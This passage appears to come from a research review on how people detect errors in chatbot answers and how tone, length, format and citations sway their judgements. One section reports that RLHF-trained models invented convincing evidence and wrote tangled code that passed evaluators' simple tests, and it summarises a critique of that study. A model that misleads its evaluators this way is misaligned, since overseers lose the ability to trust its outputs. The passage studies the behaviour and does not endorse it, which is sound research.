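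The 13% is not an exact measure of how often readers noticed errors, because a low-accuracy answer need not contain one. Three verdicts of "maybe" and one of "yes" were enough to put an answer in that group. "Valid" is also vaguer than "accurate", and a reader might call an answer valid because it is sensible and on topic. The doctors' low score is weak evidence about errors too, because readers found the doctors' answers harder to understand than GPT-3's, and several of the published examples are terse or garbled.

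Unlike these patients, programmers know something about the subject and can often test an answer by running it. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) examined 517 answers that ChatGPT, then using GPT-3.5, gave to questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another. They found incorrect information in 52% of the answers. They then gave 12 programmers, 11 of them students, 20 minutes to work through up to eight questions, five of which ChatGPT had answered incorrectly. Each ChatGPT answer appeared beside one by a human programmer, with no labels to show which was which. The participants could search the web and run code, but they couldn't look at Stack Overflow or use ChatGPT.

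All 12 participants ran some of the code, but they still failed to identify incorrect answers 39% of the time. The researchers don't explain how they converted a five-point correctness rating into success or failure, and they give no false-alarm rate, so d′ is unknown. The participants did notice a difference in quality, giving ChatGPT's answers an average correctness rating of 3.21 and the human answers 4.41. When the researchers asked participants about the errors they had missed, seven mentioned ChatGPT's logical, thorough and readable explanations, and six mentioned their own lack of expertise.

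The programmers preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were incorrect. Five of the eight ChatGPT answers were incorrect, so about 63% of the preferred answers would have been incorrect if correctness had played no part in the choice and the programmers had seen all eight equally often. With 12 programmers and eight questions, the difference between 63% and 77% is weak evidence that they were drawn to wrong answers.

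### Knowing the particular fact

People generally believe they catch errors on subjects they know. Most of the ChatGPT users interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) said they could usually tell whether an answer was accurate, especially on a familiar subject. One noticed mistakes on topics they were already researching, and another sometimes suspected an error because the wording seemed odd. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Of those who used tools like ChatGPT, 68% reported coming across fabricated content, and more than half of these people said they had recognised it by its poor quality. People can only report the errors they noticed, as one respondent acknowledged: "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected".

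Experiments give less support to the idea that familiarity helps. Kabir and colleagues found no significant relationship between the programmers' expertise in a topic and the errors they overlooked, although 12 people are too few to rule one out. Łajewska and colleagues found no advantage for workers who called themselves familiar with a topic. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) describes an experiment that gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, whose opening answer was wrong for half of the questions. When the chatbot was wrong, people who felt more familiar with the topic were less likely to choose the right answer. People who scored higher on a self-rated measure of chatbot literacy, which covers knowledge of AI and chatbots, were more likely to choose it.

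All three studies relied on people's own reports of how well they knew a topic. As with the Malbec answer, these reports are only a rough guide to whether people know the particular fact. Feeling familiar with a topic may also make people less inclined to check. One of Yazan's questions asks which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. The chatbot answered Venezuela, but the correct answer is Colombia. Someone who has travelled in the region and read about its wildlife may feel quite sure of Venezuela, while someone who knows nothing about it has more reason to look it up.

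Zhu and colleagues measured how well people detect errors when everyone has the relevant fact. They showed each participant a picture for six seconds, then a sentence about it, one word at a time. The participant then decided whether the sentence matched the picture. In half of the 120 trials, the sentence contained an error made by Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that describes images. They chose this task because it requires very little background knowledge.

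Participants were right on an average of 101 of the 120 trials, or 84%. Chance here is 50%, since half the sentences were false and participants could answer only yes or no. Recognition was 91% for errors about how things in the picture relate to each other, 89% for errors about which objects it contains, and 86% for errors about attributes such as their number or state, but these differences were not statistically significant. If these three figures describe only the false sentences, participants must have judged about 80% of the true ones correctly for the overall average to be 84%. That would mean a hit rate of about 88%, a false-alarm rate of about 20% and a d′ of about 2.0, roughly four times the figure for the medical answers. It would also mean that, unlike most of the raters described so far, they were slightly too ready to call a sentence wrong.

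The main purpose of the experiment was to record brain activity through electrodes on the scalp, a method called electroencephalography (EEG). When participants went on to catch an error, their brain signals about a tenth and a fifth of a second after the word that made the sentence false were stronger than when they missed the error, and stronger than for words in true sentences. Zhu and colleagues link these early signals to attention. This suggests that people who missed an error had mostly overlooked the word, rather than doubting it and then dismissing the doubt.

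The recordings can't show why the signal was weak. The cause could be inattention to the sentence or missing knowledge, since someone who never noticed how many cups were in the picture couldn't tell that "three" was wrong. Either explanation could also apply when a reader who has never heard which grapes grow in Penedès misses an error about them. The experiment is also far from ordinary reading, because the participants judged one sentence at a time and knew that their only job was to find mismatches.

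### Being prompted to look

Nahar's warning is the clearest evidence that prompting people to look for errors matters, because the researchers assigned it at random and changed nothing else. In other comparisons, both the instructions and the material differed, so their effects can't be separated. For example, participants in the EEG experiment were explicitly asked to verify the material, while those who rated the Malbec answers were not.

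Zheng and colleagues studied a situation closer to everyday use, in which a simulated assistant helped participants with decisions such as choosing a smart lock, planning a night in New York or finding a flat in Chicago. In the pilot test, each of 21 people read one correct answer, one with a factual error that contradicted a linked source, and one that broke a requirement stated in the task, for example by proposing an installation in two weeks when the deadline was one week. Six people identified the broken requirement and one identified the factual error. With so few people, the difference could be due to chance, and the true detection rate for the factual errors could be as high as 24%. But a real difference would make sense, because the requirements stayed on the screen next to the answer, whereas participants had to open a source to find the factual error.

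The researchers judged that too few people would notice factual errors for the main experiment to measure anything, so they planted only answers that broke a requirement. The instructions told the 180 participants to compare each answer with the requirements but never used the word "error". Half of the participants first answered two questions from the assistant about their preferences. Participants could accept an answer unchanged or ask for changes in writing. Those who had not answered the assistant's questions named the planted problem in 38% of the flawed answers, compared with 30% for those who had. The difference was not statistically significant.

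Participants who answered the assistant's questions accepted more answers, both flawed and correct. They left 52% of flawed answers unchanged, up from 39% without the questions, and 76% of correct answers, up from 61%. If any request for a change counts as flagging an error, d′ was 0.56 without the questions and 0.66 with them. By this measure, the questions mainly made participants less willing to object and had little effect on how well they could tell good answers from bad. The measure is rough because participants also requested changes to suit their own taste.

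Participants also did not report every problem they said they had noticed. At the end, the researchers explained each planted problem and asked whether the participant had noticed it at the time. The share who said yes was 50% without the assistant's questions and 40% with them, higher than the share who had named the problem in writing. When participants said they had noticed a problem, they had named it only 72% of the time, and 24% of the time they had left the faulty paragraph unchanged. Some of this may be hindsight, since people can easily believe they noticed a problem once it has been explained to them. The rest would be errors that people noticed but did not report, which no rating of the answer would reveal.

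### The chance to check

A reader who doesn't know a fact can look it up, but many don't. Zheng's participants could open each paragraph's source with one click. Those who had not answered the assistant's questions opened at least one source for 46% of answers, compared with 37% for those who had.

Yazan and colleagues gave participants a button on each question that opened a Google search, paid them £0.10 per question for accuracy, and used a browser extension to record which pages they visited. Participants still accepted wrong answers from the chatbot. Whether they checked depended more on their general trust in chatbots than on the particular answer, so some checked every answer and others checked none. Participants who consulted another AI tool were more likely to be right, but those who visited ordinary web pages were not.

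The design of the questions helps explain why searching did so little. For the chatbot's wrong answer, the researchers chose the most common misleading answer in the search results, so anyone who searched was likely to find the same mistake. They made the questions this hard because current models correctly answered most of the questions they had planned to reuse, which earlier models had failed. Current models still struggled with questions on which sources conflict or match only part of the question. The earlier comparison between o3 and gpt-5-thinking assumed that the errors left in better models are as easy to spot as older ones, and this finding is a reason to doubt that. GPT-4.1 is well behind the best models of late 2026, whose remaining errors may be even harder to check.

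Search also failed to help people catch wrong answers in a small experiment by Huang and Hong (2025), *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*. Fifteen students judged GPT-3.5's answers to 30 questions about Alzheimer's disease, first from their own knowledge and then with ten Google results beside each answer. Only two answers were wrong. On average, participants caught 1.0 of the two without search results and 0.53 with them. The share of correct answers they accepted rose from 70% to 77% with the search results. Huang and Hong write in their introduction that participants identified about 70% of the incorrect answers, but in their results that figure is the share of correct answers accepted.

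Even these numbers overstate how often students recognised errors, because the researchers counted "I'm not sure" as catching the error. Without search results, the 15 students made 30 judgements of the two wrong answers, and 15 of these counted as catches. Only three of the 15 were verdicts of "incorrect", all on whether people occasionally recover from Alzheimer's. The other twelve were "not sure". With search results, the total fell to eight, at least three of which were verdicts of "incorrect". So the search results seem to have led unsure students to accept answers, both wrong and correct, and probably didn't lead many students to drop a correct objection. On the question of whether tremor is common in Alzheimer's, some search results mentioned tremor in Parkinson's disease without clearly distinguishing the two diseases.

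Checking also takes time. The students' average time per question rose from 39 to 82 seconds when they had search results, and Huang and Hong found that those who opened more links caught more of the wrong answers. That correlation is only suggestive because it comes from 15 people and two errors. Kabir and colleagues also found that the programmers often missed errors that could only be found by running code or reading long documentation.

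Checking is harder when the material is long and dense. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, had people evaluate answers from several models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted wrong but well-formed answers as credible. They also confused correctness with qualities such as relevance and consistency, much as Hosking's raters did. But the researchers also changed the evaluation forms between rounds, so density may not be the only cause.

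### How experts compare

Experts are more likely to know the relevant fact, but they can miss errors too. Shekar and colleagues had six physicians rate answers from GPT-3 and from doctors without knowing the source, and the physicians' accuracy ratings for the two did not differ significantly. Three other physicians, who knew the source, rated GPT-3's answers as significantly less accurate than the doctors'. Some of this may reflect different standards between the two groups of raters, but stricter raters would have marked down both kinds of answer.

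This affects the results for lay people too, because the three physicians who knew the source were among the four whose verdicts were used to sort GPT-3's answers into high and low accuracy. If knowing that a machine had written the answers made them harsher, some acceptable answers ended up in the low-accuracy group, and the lay readers who called those answers valid were right.

Scientists should be as able as anyone to find errors in answers about their own work. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, studied scientists who asked questions about their own papers, using a system that retrieves passages and composes an answer. One scientist asked how engineers had tested a microphone array before putting it into service, and saw that the answer left out the main early test and got the order of events wrong. A developer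 of language models who read the same answer noticed only that it lacked detail and important information. The sequence of tests would have looked reasonable to someone outside the project.

But the scientists also missed errors. The team drew up a list of 20 kinds of error from 68 questions and answers, then watched ten more scientists evaluate answers about their own papers. These scientists found errors of correctness and completeness on their own. When they used the list, they also found problems they had overlooked, particularly subtle fabrications and faulty citations. They already knew the facts but had not thought to check those parts of the answer. The study was based on observation and interviews, so it can't separate the effect of the list from the effect of reading the answer a second time.

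## How confident wording, length and presentation change perceived accuracy

Checking a fact takes much more effort than noticing that an answer sounds confident, runs to several tidy paragraphs or looks like an encyclopedia entry. To find out whether Penedès produces Malbec, for example, a reader has to open another page, find the passage on grape varieties and decide whether to believe it. Raters who lack time or knowledge therefore rely on what they can see at a glance, and they misjudge answers whose tone, length and format have little to do with accuracy. Links to sources and agreement with the reader's opinion can influence belief in the same way, but every answer has a tone, length and format.

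### Ease of reading and belief

Psychologists call the ease with which a person takes in a message processing fluency. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) summarises research linking simpler words, larger type and stronger contrast to greater fluency, and greater fluency to higher credibility. One study it cites, by Song and Schwarz, asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Many people answer "two", although they know that the story is about Noah. People were less likely to make this mistake when the question was harder to read, probably because they read it more closely.

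Repetition also makes a statement easier to take in. People tend to believe a claim more if they have come across it before, whether or not it is true, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026) found a weak version of this pattern, in which participants rated health claims as less credible the newer the claims were to them. The correlation was −0.25 for true claims and −0.14 for false ones.

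Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero describe two theories that explain why readers might not question a fluent answer. On the Spinozan account, understanding a statement already involves accepting it, and rejecting it is a second step that needs time and attention. Truth-default theory holds that people assume others are honest until something arouses suspicion. A fluent, confident answer gives the reader little reason to take the second step or become suspicious. However, the same researchers cite a meta-analysis of more than 190,000 participants in which people wrongly rejected true information online more often than they accepted false information. In nearly all the experiments described so far, lay raters of AI answers erred in the other direction and were reluctant to call an answer wrong.

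### Assertive answers

Hosking and colleagues first measured how much factual errors count in an overall score, then tested the effect of confident wording directly. Their first experiment used 900 responses, which were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by language models and the rest by people. One group of crowd workers marked each response for ten kinds of error and was told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. A separate group scored the same responses from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

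The researchers then fitted a lasso regression, which predicts the score from the kinds of error present and gives a weight of zero to any kind that adds little to the prediction. Each remaining weight estimates how much the score falls when that kind of error is present. Six of the ten kinds had nonzero weights. Refusing a reasonable request lowered scores the most, while factual errors and misstatements of what the request contained lowered them much less.

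The low weight for factual errors could mean that people noticed the errors and didn't much mind, or that they never noticed them, since nobody had asked the second group to check. Unreliable marking could also contribute, because noise usually shrinks a regression weight. The regression used the errors that crowd workers marked rather than the actual errors, and the workers agreed less about factual errors than about any other kind. Whatever the explanation, the overall score alone is a poor guide to whether the facts are right.

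The first group also gave overall scores after working through the list of errors. Their scores followed nearly every kind of error more closely than the second group's did. Hosking and colleagues conclude that looking for errors changes what people value in an answer. That is plausible, but the same people marked the errors and gave the scores, so their general impression of each response could have influenced both and produced some of the closer match.

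For the second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions about writing style. One asked for a cautious and uncertain response, as if the model were unfamiliar with the topic, and another for an authoritative and persuasive one. Two more asked for simple or complex language. The models were those from the first experiment plus Llama 2 13B, all from 2023. Crowd workers again marked errors, and the researchers acted as the experts and labelled 300 responses to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the share of responses, excluding refusals, that each group marked as factually wrong.

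| Instruction to the model | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowd workers reported the most errors in the cautious responses, where the researchers found the fewest, and the fewest in the assertive responses, where the researchers found nearly the most. They caught at most about 57% of the wrong cautious responses and 9% of the wrong assertive ones, assuming every response they flagged was wrong. The researchers probably lowered both figures by taking the majority verdict of several raters, which misses errors that only a minority notice.

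The researchers' labels are a weak point. They knew what they expected to find, and they could usually have told from a response's tone which instruction had produced it. The percentages also imply that they labelled only 50 to 60 usable responses in each style, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is six errors versus fourteen and could be due to chance. But the finding doesn't depend on that difference. Crowd workers flagged cautious responses more than three times as often as assertive ones. If tone and its side effects had no influence, the cautious responses must have contained about three times as many errors, and the researchers' labels would have to be wrong about which style had more.

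Differences other than tone may also have contributed to the extra errors that crowd workers saw in cautious responses. For example, when Cohere's Command model was instructed to be cautious and asked how to make sloe gin, its response included a disclaimer about not knowing much about sloe gin and a description of how to make ordinary gin, which made it off topic as well as hesitant. Crowd workers marked 14.6% of the cautious responses as irrelevant, compared with 3.9% of the assertive ones, and in the first experiment they had given lower factuality ratings to responses that didn't fit the request. Some of the extra errors may therefore reflect annoyance at an unhelpful answer.

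Crowd workers also missed more repetition in assertive responses. The researchers found repetition in 10.5% of these responses, while crowd workers reported it in 1.2%. With no style instruction, the figures were 5.1% and 3.2%. These percentages represent few responses, but repetition is a useful test because raters can detect it from the text alone. If the difference is real, a confident tone makes people read less critically even when they need no outside knowledge to notice a fault.

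A third group of raters judged how assertive each response was, and their ratings correlated at 0.68 with the overall quality scores. Different people gave the two ratings, so the correlation can't come from a few generous raters marking everything high. But the researchers asked the third group how "assertive and persuasive" each response was, and a good answer is usually persuasive, so the correlation doesn't show how much an assertive tone alone raises an answer's score. Hosking and colleagues leave open whether assertiveness makes answers seem better or good answers seem more assertive.

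### The same text as a page, a chat and a voice

In two preregistered experiments with 1,222 participants in Britain in 2023, Anderl and colleagues kept the words the same and changed only how people received them. Each participant received short texts on topics such as appendicitis, Slovenia and the Titanic in one of three forms: a static encyclopedia page, a screen recording of a chatbot typing the answer, or a video of a voice assistant speaking it. Half of the texts were accurate, and the rest contained two to four errors each. Some errors were contradictions that anyone could catch, such as advice to make loud noises near a wolf so that it doesn't notice you. Participants rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable each text was.

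Participants rated accurate texts higher than inaccurate ones in both experiments, but the gap was smaller for the voice assistant than for the page (p < 0.001 in the first experiment and p = 0.008 in the second). The evidence is weaker for the chatbot, where the gap was significantly smaller than for the page in the second experiment (p = 0.029) but not in the first (p = 0.212). The paper's abstract reads as if both experiments had found this difference. The second experiment used only four of the original six topics. One of the dropped topics was the number of bones in the human body, where people in the chatbot and voice groups had found the inaccurate version slightly more credible than the accurate one. Dropping it should have made a difference between chatbot and page harder to find, which makes the later result a little more convincing.

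Participants found the same text more credible from a voice assistant than from an encyclopedia page, and reputation doesn't explain why. When asked about sources in general, they rated encyclopedias as the most trustworthy. In the second experiment, removing the names and branding of Wikipedia, ChatGPT and Alexa for half the participants made no detectable difference.

Participants found the voice assistant harder to follow than the page, so fluency doesn't explain the difference in credibility either. They reported a stronger sense of dealing with an intelligent being when they heard the voice or watched the chatbot. Anderl and colleagues suggest that people carry over the habit of expecting the other person in a conversation to be truthful. Pace is a simpler explanation, since a listener can't easily return to an earlier sentence and a person watching a recording has to read at the speed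 at which the text appears. In *Simulated Wikipedia seen as less credible than ChatGPT and Alexa in experiment*, an article in *The Signpost*, a newspaper for Wikipedia's editors, Bayer points to an earlier study in which people found Wikipedia and ChatGPT equally credible when ChatGPT's conversational side was less obvious.

Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero used still images to remove the difference in pace. Their 405 participants, mostly women and many of them students, read four health texts in Polish, presented as an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. Format had no significant effect on the credibility ratings of the two true texts, which averaged between 3.09 and 3.20 on a five-point scale. The false texts averaged 2.17 as an article, 2.56 as a chatbot conversation and 2.83 as a forum post. How often participants used chatbots made no difference to how credible they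 found the chatbot version.

Two false texts are limited evidence for a general claim, particularly when one of them promotes drinking urine as a treatment. The formats also differed in more than conversational style. The article had a photograph, and the forum showed a username that hinted at medical expertise. Still, the forum's high ratings are a reason to doubt that the effect is specific to AI. The experiment also suggests that pace does not fully explain the chatbot effect in Anderl's second experiment.

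### Longer explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied the length of explanations and the confidence of their wording. Their 301 participants in the United States saw a question, a model's answer and usually an explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions from academic subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o had answered short trivia questions. The models answered between 50% and 63% of the questions correctly, because the researchers had deliberately included many on which the models' confidence was low.

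When the models explained their answers in their usual style, participants were poor at telling which were right. Given one correct and one wrong answer at random, they had more confidence in the correct one about 59% or 60% of the time, below the 70% of rater A in the earlier example. The probabilities the models assigned internally to possible answers, or to whether a proposed answer was true, favoured the correct answer 75% to 78% of the time. Participants never saw these probabilities, and the explanations conveyed little of the difference between them.

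In a second set of experiments, the researchers told the models to write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and used three response lengths. For GPT-3.5, long explanations had a median of 115 words, short ones had 34, and responses with only the answer and the expression of certainty had about nine. The wording strongly affected participants' confidence with all three models. Participants were also more confident when explanations were long than when they were short, and least confident when there was no explanation.

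Longer explanations made readers less ready to doubt an answer but didn't help them separate right answers from wrong ones. Readers scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence of no real difference between the two conditions. A reader who doesn't know the subject can't easily tell a good reason from a bad one. In one example, two carts collide and stick together, and GPT-3.5 correctly answers that they then have the same velocity. Told to sound unsure, it justified its doubt by suggesting that the carts might move in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

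Hosking and colleagues also found that people preferred longer responses, up to the point where repetition became a problem. Other changes of style may matter less. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people made predictions from two datasets with different kinds of explanation. The study found no evidence that the kind of explanation substantially changed how well people's confidence tracked their accuracy, though the choice of dataset did. This is a different measure from confidence in a model's answer, so the result doesn't contradict the effect of length, but it is a reason not to assume that every persuasive feature distorts judgement.

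### What training on approval does to these cues

Developers use human judgements to train models as well as to test them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then adjust the original model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. Correctness raises an answer's rating only to the extent that raters can recognise it. If raters also favour a confident tone and extra length, training will tend to produce more of both.

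Hosking and colleagues offer early evidence that preference training may make models more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was more assertive than the other models at the same level of perceived quality. The models came from different companies and differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of that training. Steyvers and colleagues also suspect that preference training makes explanations too convincing, but they suggest that a model may instead simply generate text that fits the answer it has already given.

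Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one task, a model based on Llama 2 7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one trained on general preference votes and the other on human judgements of similar arguments. In the other task, a model based on DeepSeek-Coder 7B wrote programs. It was rewarded automatically for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

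For each task and reward, people then judged 250 outputs from before training and 250 from after, without knowing which were which. Correctness barely changed in any of the three comparisons, but approval rose. The table shows how much approval rose, the share of all verdicts that were mistaken, and the hit rate for wrong outputs, which is 100% minus what Wen and colleagues call the false positive rate.

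| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Mistaken verdicts | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 53.3% → 29.8% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 59.0% → 34.9% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 70.4% → 52.1% |

These evaluators were more skilled than most lay raters. The 35 people who judged the answers were mainly teachers, writers, editors and students, and the ten who judged programs were students with Python experience. They earned more for correct verdicts, but had only three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments, which would take roughly 15 minutes to read, so evaluators could search a passage for support but could hardly read it all.

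A longer time limit might have helped, though more time alone doesn't guarantee better judgements. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), the time people spent on a judgement barely correlated with whether they got it right (r = 0.10). Wen's evaluators also spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after training than on those it wrote before, so laziness doesn't explain the extra mistakes.

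Before training, the question-answering model sometimes invented irrelevant or nonsensical evidence. After training, the evidence it invented, including some statistics, appeared to support its answers. Programs written after training were also harder to read and better at passing the evaluators' own tests. For one problem, the program written before training passed 58.1% of the full set of tests, and the one written after training passed 32.6%. An evaluator could see from the earlier program's clear structure that it missed a condition. The later program's logic was tangled, so the evaluator wrote three tests instead, and the program passed all of them.

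When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, approval of wrong outputs rose much less, which suggests that the imperfect reward was the cause. However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that the reward was far worse than in ordinary training. The code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from them, and the reward models were not given the passages at all. The model being trained usually lacked the information to find the right answer, and the reward model lacked the information to identify it, so training could reward little except a convincing argument.

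Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general preferences and, using the original set-up, reproduced the rise in reward without a gain in accuracy. They then gave both models the full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and made some smaller changes, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation, so their results don't show whether people would find the remaining wrong answers more convincing than before.

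They also didn't rerun the training on programs, but found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the solutions, which could have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. In a fuller version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect on programs. Wen and colleagues reply there that many companies can't afford to train on long texts, and that hiding the passage imitates people who have no time to check a long source.

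The critique greatly weakens the claim that standard RLHF makes models misleading, but the evaluators' mistakes still show what can happen when the source of the reward has no access to the facts. A lay rater who doesn't know which grapes grow in Penedès is in much the same position as a reward model without the passage. The rerun suggests that a model given the facts can gain more by being right than by being persuasive, at least where the reward favours correct answers. Real preference data includes judgements made with and without access to the facts, and neither group measured how much damage a realistic mixture does.

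### When style is a fair clue

Judging answers by their style can help raters find errors if the chatbot expresses doubt more often when it is wrong. Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, and that it expresses doubt in 60% of the wrong answers but only 20% of the correct ones. Then 25% of the doubtful answers are wrong, compared with about 5% of the confident ones. A lay rater who flagged every doubtful answer would have a d′ of about 1.1 without knowing anything about the subjects, which is better than rater A's 0.76. If the chatbot expressed doubt equally often in correct and wrong answers, the same strategy would give a d′ of zero.

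People learn to rely on such clues from experience. Anderl and colleagues cite work by Scholl, Greifeneder and Bless in which the effect of fluency on belief depended on whether relying on fluency had served people well before. When a person writes a clear, detailed explanation, it often reflects knowledge, because such an explanation is hard to write without it. A language model can produce equally clear and detailed explanations whether or not they are correct, so relying on these qualities may fail with chatbots even though it works reasonably well with textbooks.

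Training can also remove clues that help evaluators spot errors. Before training, Wen's question-answering model often contradicted itself when it was wrong, and evaluators used the contradictions to reject its answers. After training, its wrong answers were more consistent. The people who told Ryser and colleagues that they recognised fabrications by their poor quality relied on a similar clue, which helps only with models that write badly when they are wrong.

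Developers could instead make the wording more informative. Steyvers and colleagues reanalysed only the ratings in which the expressed certainty matched the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" when the probability was low. Participants' confidence was then closer to the models' real accuracy, and they were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation using existing ratings, so no participant had used a chatbot that consistently worded its answers this way. In the multiple-choice experiments, matched wording didn't make participants' own answers more accurate, because most of them didn't know enough about the subject to correct the model even when they doubted its answer.

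## How cited sources change belief in an answer

A link to a source lets a reader check an answer, which confident wording does not. But a link may also make an answer more believable to people who never open it, even when the source doesn't support it. The page about wine tours in Penedès, for instance, was on the right subject but didn't support the claim about Malbec.

Four properties of an answer can affect how much readers believe it. Readers can see at a glance whether the answer has a source, but they have to open and read the source to find out whether it supports the statement. They may judge how reputable the source is from its name alone, if the name is visible. The website may also tell them that AI wrote the answer. None of these properties shows whether the statement is true, because even a reputable page that supports it can be out of date, like the museum's page of opening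 hours.

### Links and AI labels on the same text

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, kept the text of each answer the same and varied how it was presented. In March and April 2024, 4,927 US adults recruited through Prolific each read answers to nine questions, on topics such as gun control, inflation and how often adults need vaccines. The answers came from the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. One group saw only the text and was told that AI had written it. A second group also saw clickable links. A third saw the text without links, laid out like an ordinary Google search snippet, and was told that AI had not written it. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was on seven-point scales, which the researchers averaged into a trust score after reversing the bias rating. Participants also rated how willing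 they were to share the answer with a friend.

Links raised the trust score by 0.091 points and willingness to share by 0.121. Trust scores in the group with links had a standard deviation of about 1.25 points, so the effect on trust was about 0.07 standard deviations. A randomly chosen trust rating of an answer with links would be higher than one of an answer without links about 52% of the time.

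The evidence that people trust text less when they think AI wrote it is weaker than Li and Aral's summary suggests. Answers in the ordinary search layout scored 0.043 points higher on trust and 0.141 higher on willingness to share than answers in the layout labelled as AI. Both differences are significant in the main analysis, but that analysis treats the nine ratings from each participant as independent. Li and Aral also ran a randomisation test, which repeatedly shuffles the group assignments and counts how often a difference as large as the real one appears by chance. For trust, this happened in 27% of the shuffles. The difference in sharing remained significant (p = 0.024), as did the effects of links on trust (p = 0.030) and sharing (p = 0.044). However, the label may not have caused the difference in sharing, because the layout changed too. Anderl and colleagues found that format alone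 can affect credibility when they studied encyclopedia pages and voice assistants.

Without correct and wrong versions of each answer, the experiment can't show whether links also helped anyone tell the two apart.

### One bad link among good ones

Li and Aral conclude that links raise trust even when they are invalid, but they tested only one bad link per answer. For each participant in the group with links, three answers chosen at random from seven of the nine had one good link replaced with a bad one. The bad link was broken in five of the seven answers and led to an irrelevant page in the other two. The swap lowered trust by 0.021 points, with a p-value of 0.41 from the randomisation test. That p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.05 points either way, so one bad link might not lower trust at all, or might lower it by 0.07 points, which is most of what links added. The experiment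 doesn't show how people would treat an answer whose links were all bad.

Most participants probably never discovered the bad link. Participants who saw links spent about six seconds longer per answer than those who saw only the AI text, and made about one extra click for every three answers, though not necessarily on a link. They spent the extra time mainly on the first three answers. Participants whose first answer contained a bad link did not trust that answer detectably less.

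Google's system also made two errors of its own, so the researchers left those two answers out of the comparison. The answer on fighting inflation recommended raising government spending and cutting taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and the article it cited was about fighting deflation. The answer on vaccines limited a booster to people aged 19 to 26, when the cited article recommended it for a much wider age range. Nine answers from January 2024 are far too few to estimate how often answers misrepresent their sources. Links significantly raised trust on only three of the nine topics, but one of these was inflation, where links made people more willing to believe a wrong answer even though checking the cited article could have revealed the error.

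In another group, highlighting showed whether the web backed each statement, and this affected trust much more than links did. Green meant that Google had found similar content, and orange meant that it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. The researchers placed the colours by hand, using orange for claims with conflicting evidence online. Answers with only orange highlighting scored 0.338 points lower on trust than answers with both colours, a difference nearly four times the effect of links. Across both versions, highlighting lowered trust by 0.157 points compared with plain text. If participants saw the two versions about equally often, answers with both colours were trusted about as much as plain text, and nearly all the loss came from answers with only orange. People therefore responded to signs of whether claims were supported when they could see them without clicking.

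### Numbered citations that few people looked behind

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people from Prolific each typed in ten questions of their choice and rated their trust in GPT-4's answers from 1 to 10, all on one day in March 2024. The researchers cut each answer to three sentences and showed it with no citations, one citation or five citations.

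After GPT-4 wrote an answer, the website searched Google for that answer and listed the top results as its citations. GPT-4 had therefore not used these sources, and a "valid" citation was a page on the same subject, whether or not it supported the answer. Some participants instead received random citations, taken from earlier participants' questions.

Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Having any citation raised trust by about 0.17 standard deviations, more than twice the effect of links in Li and Aral's experiment, but five citations raised it little more than one did. This analysis also treats each person's ratings as independent. If differences between people accounted for 30% of the variation in ratings, the margins of error should be nearly twice as wide, and the gain from citations would be only narrowly statistically significant.

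Participants trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones, by 0.27 points after adjustment for age, education and other characteristics. This gap probably doesn't mean they noticed the mismatch, because each citation appeared as a bare number in brackets, and its web address became visible only when a participant moved the mouse over the number. Participants did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%), and in the rest, random and valid citations looked the same.

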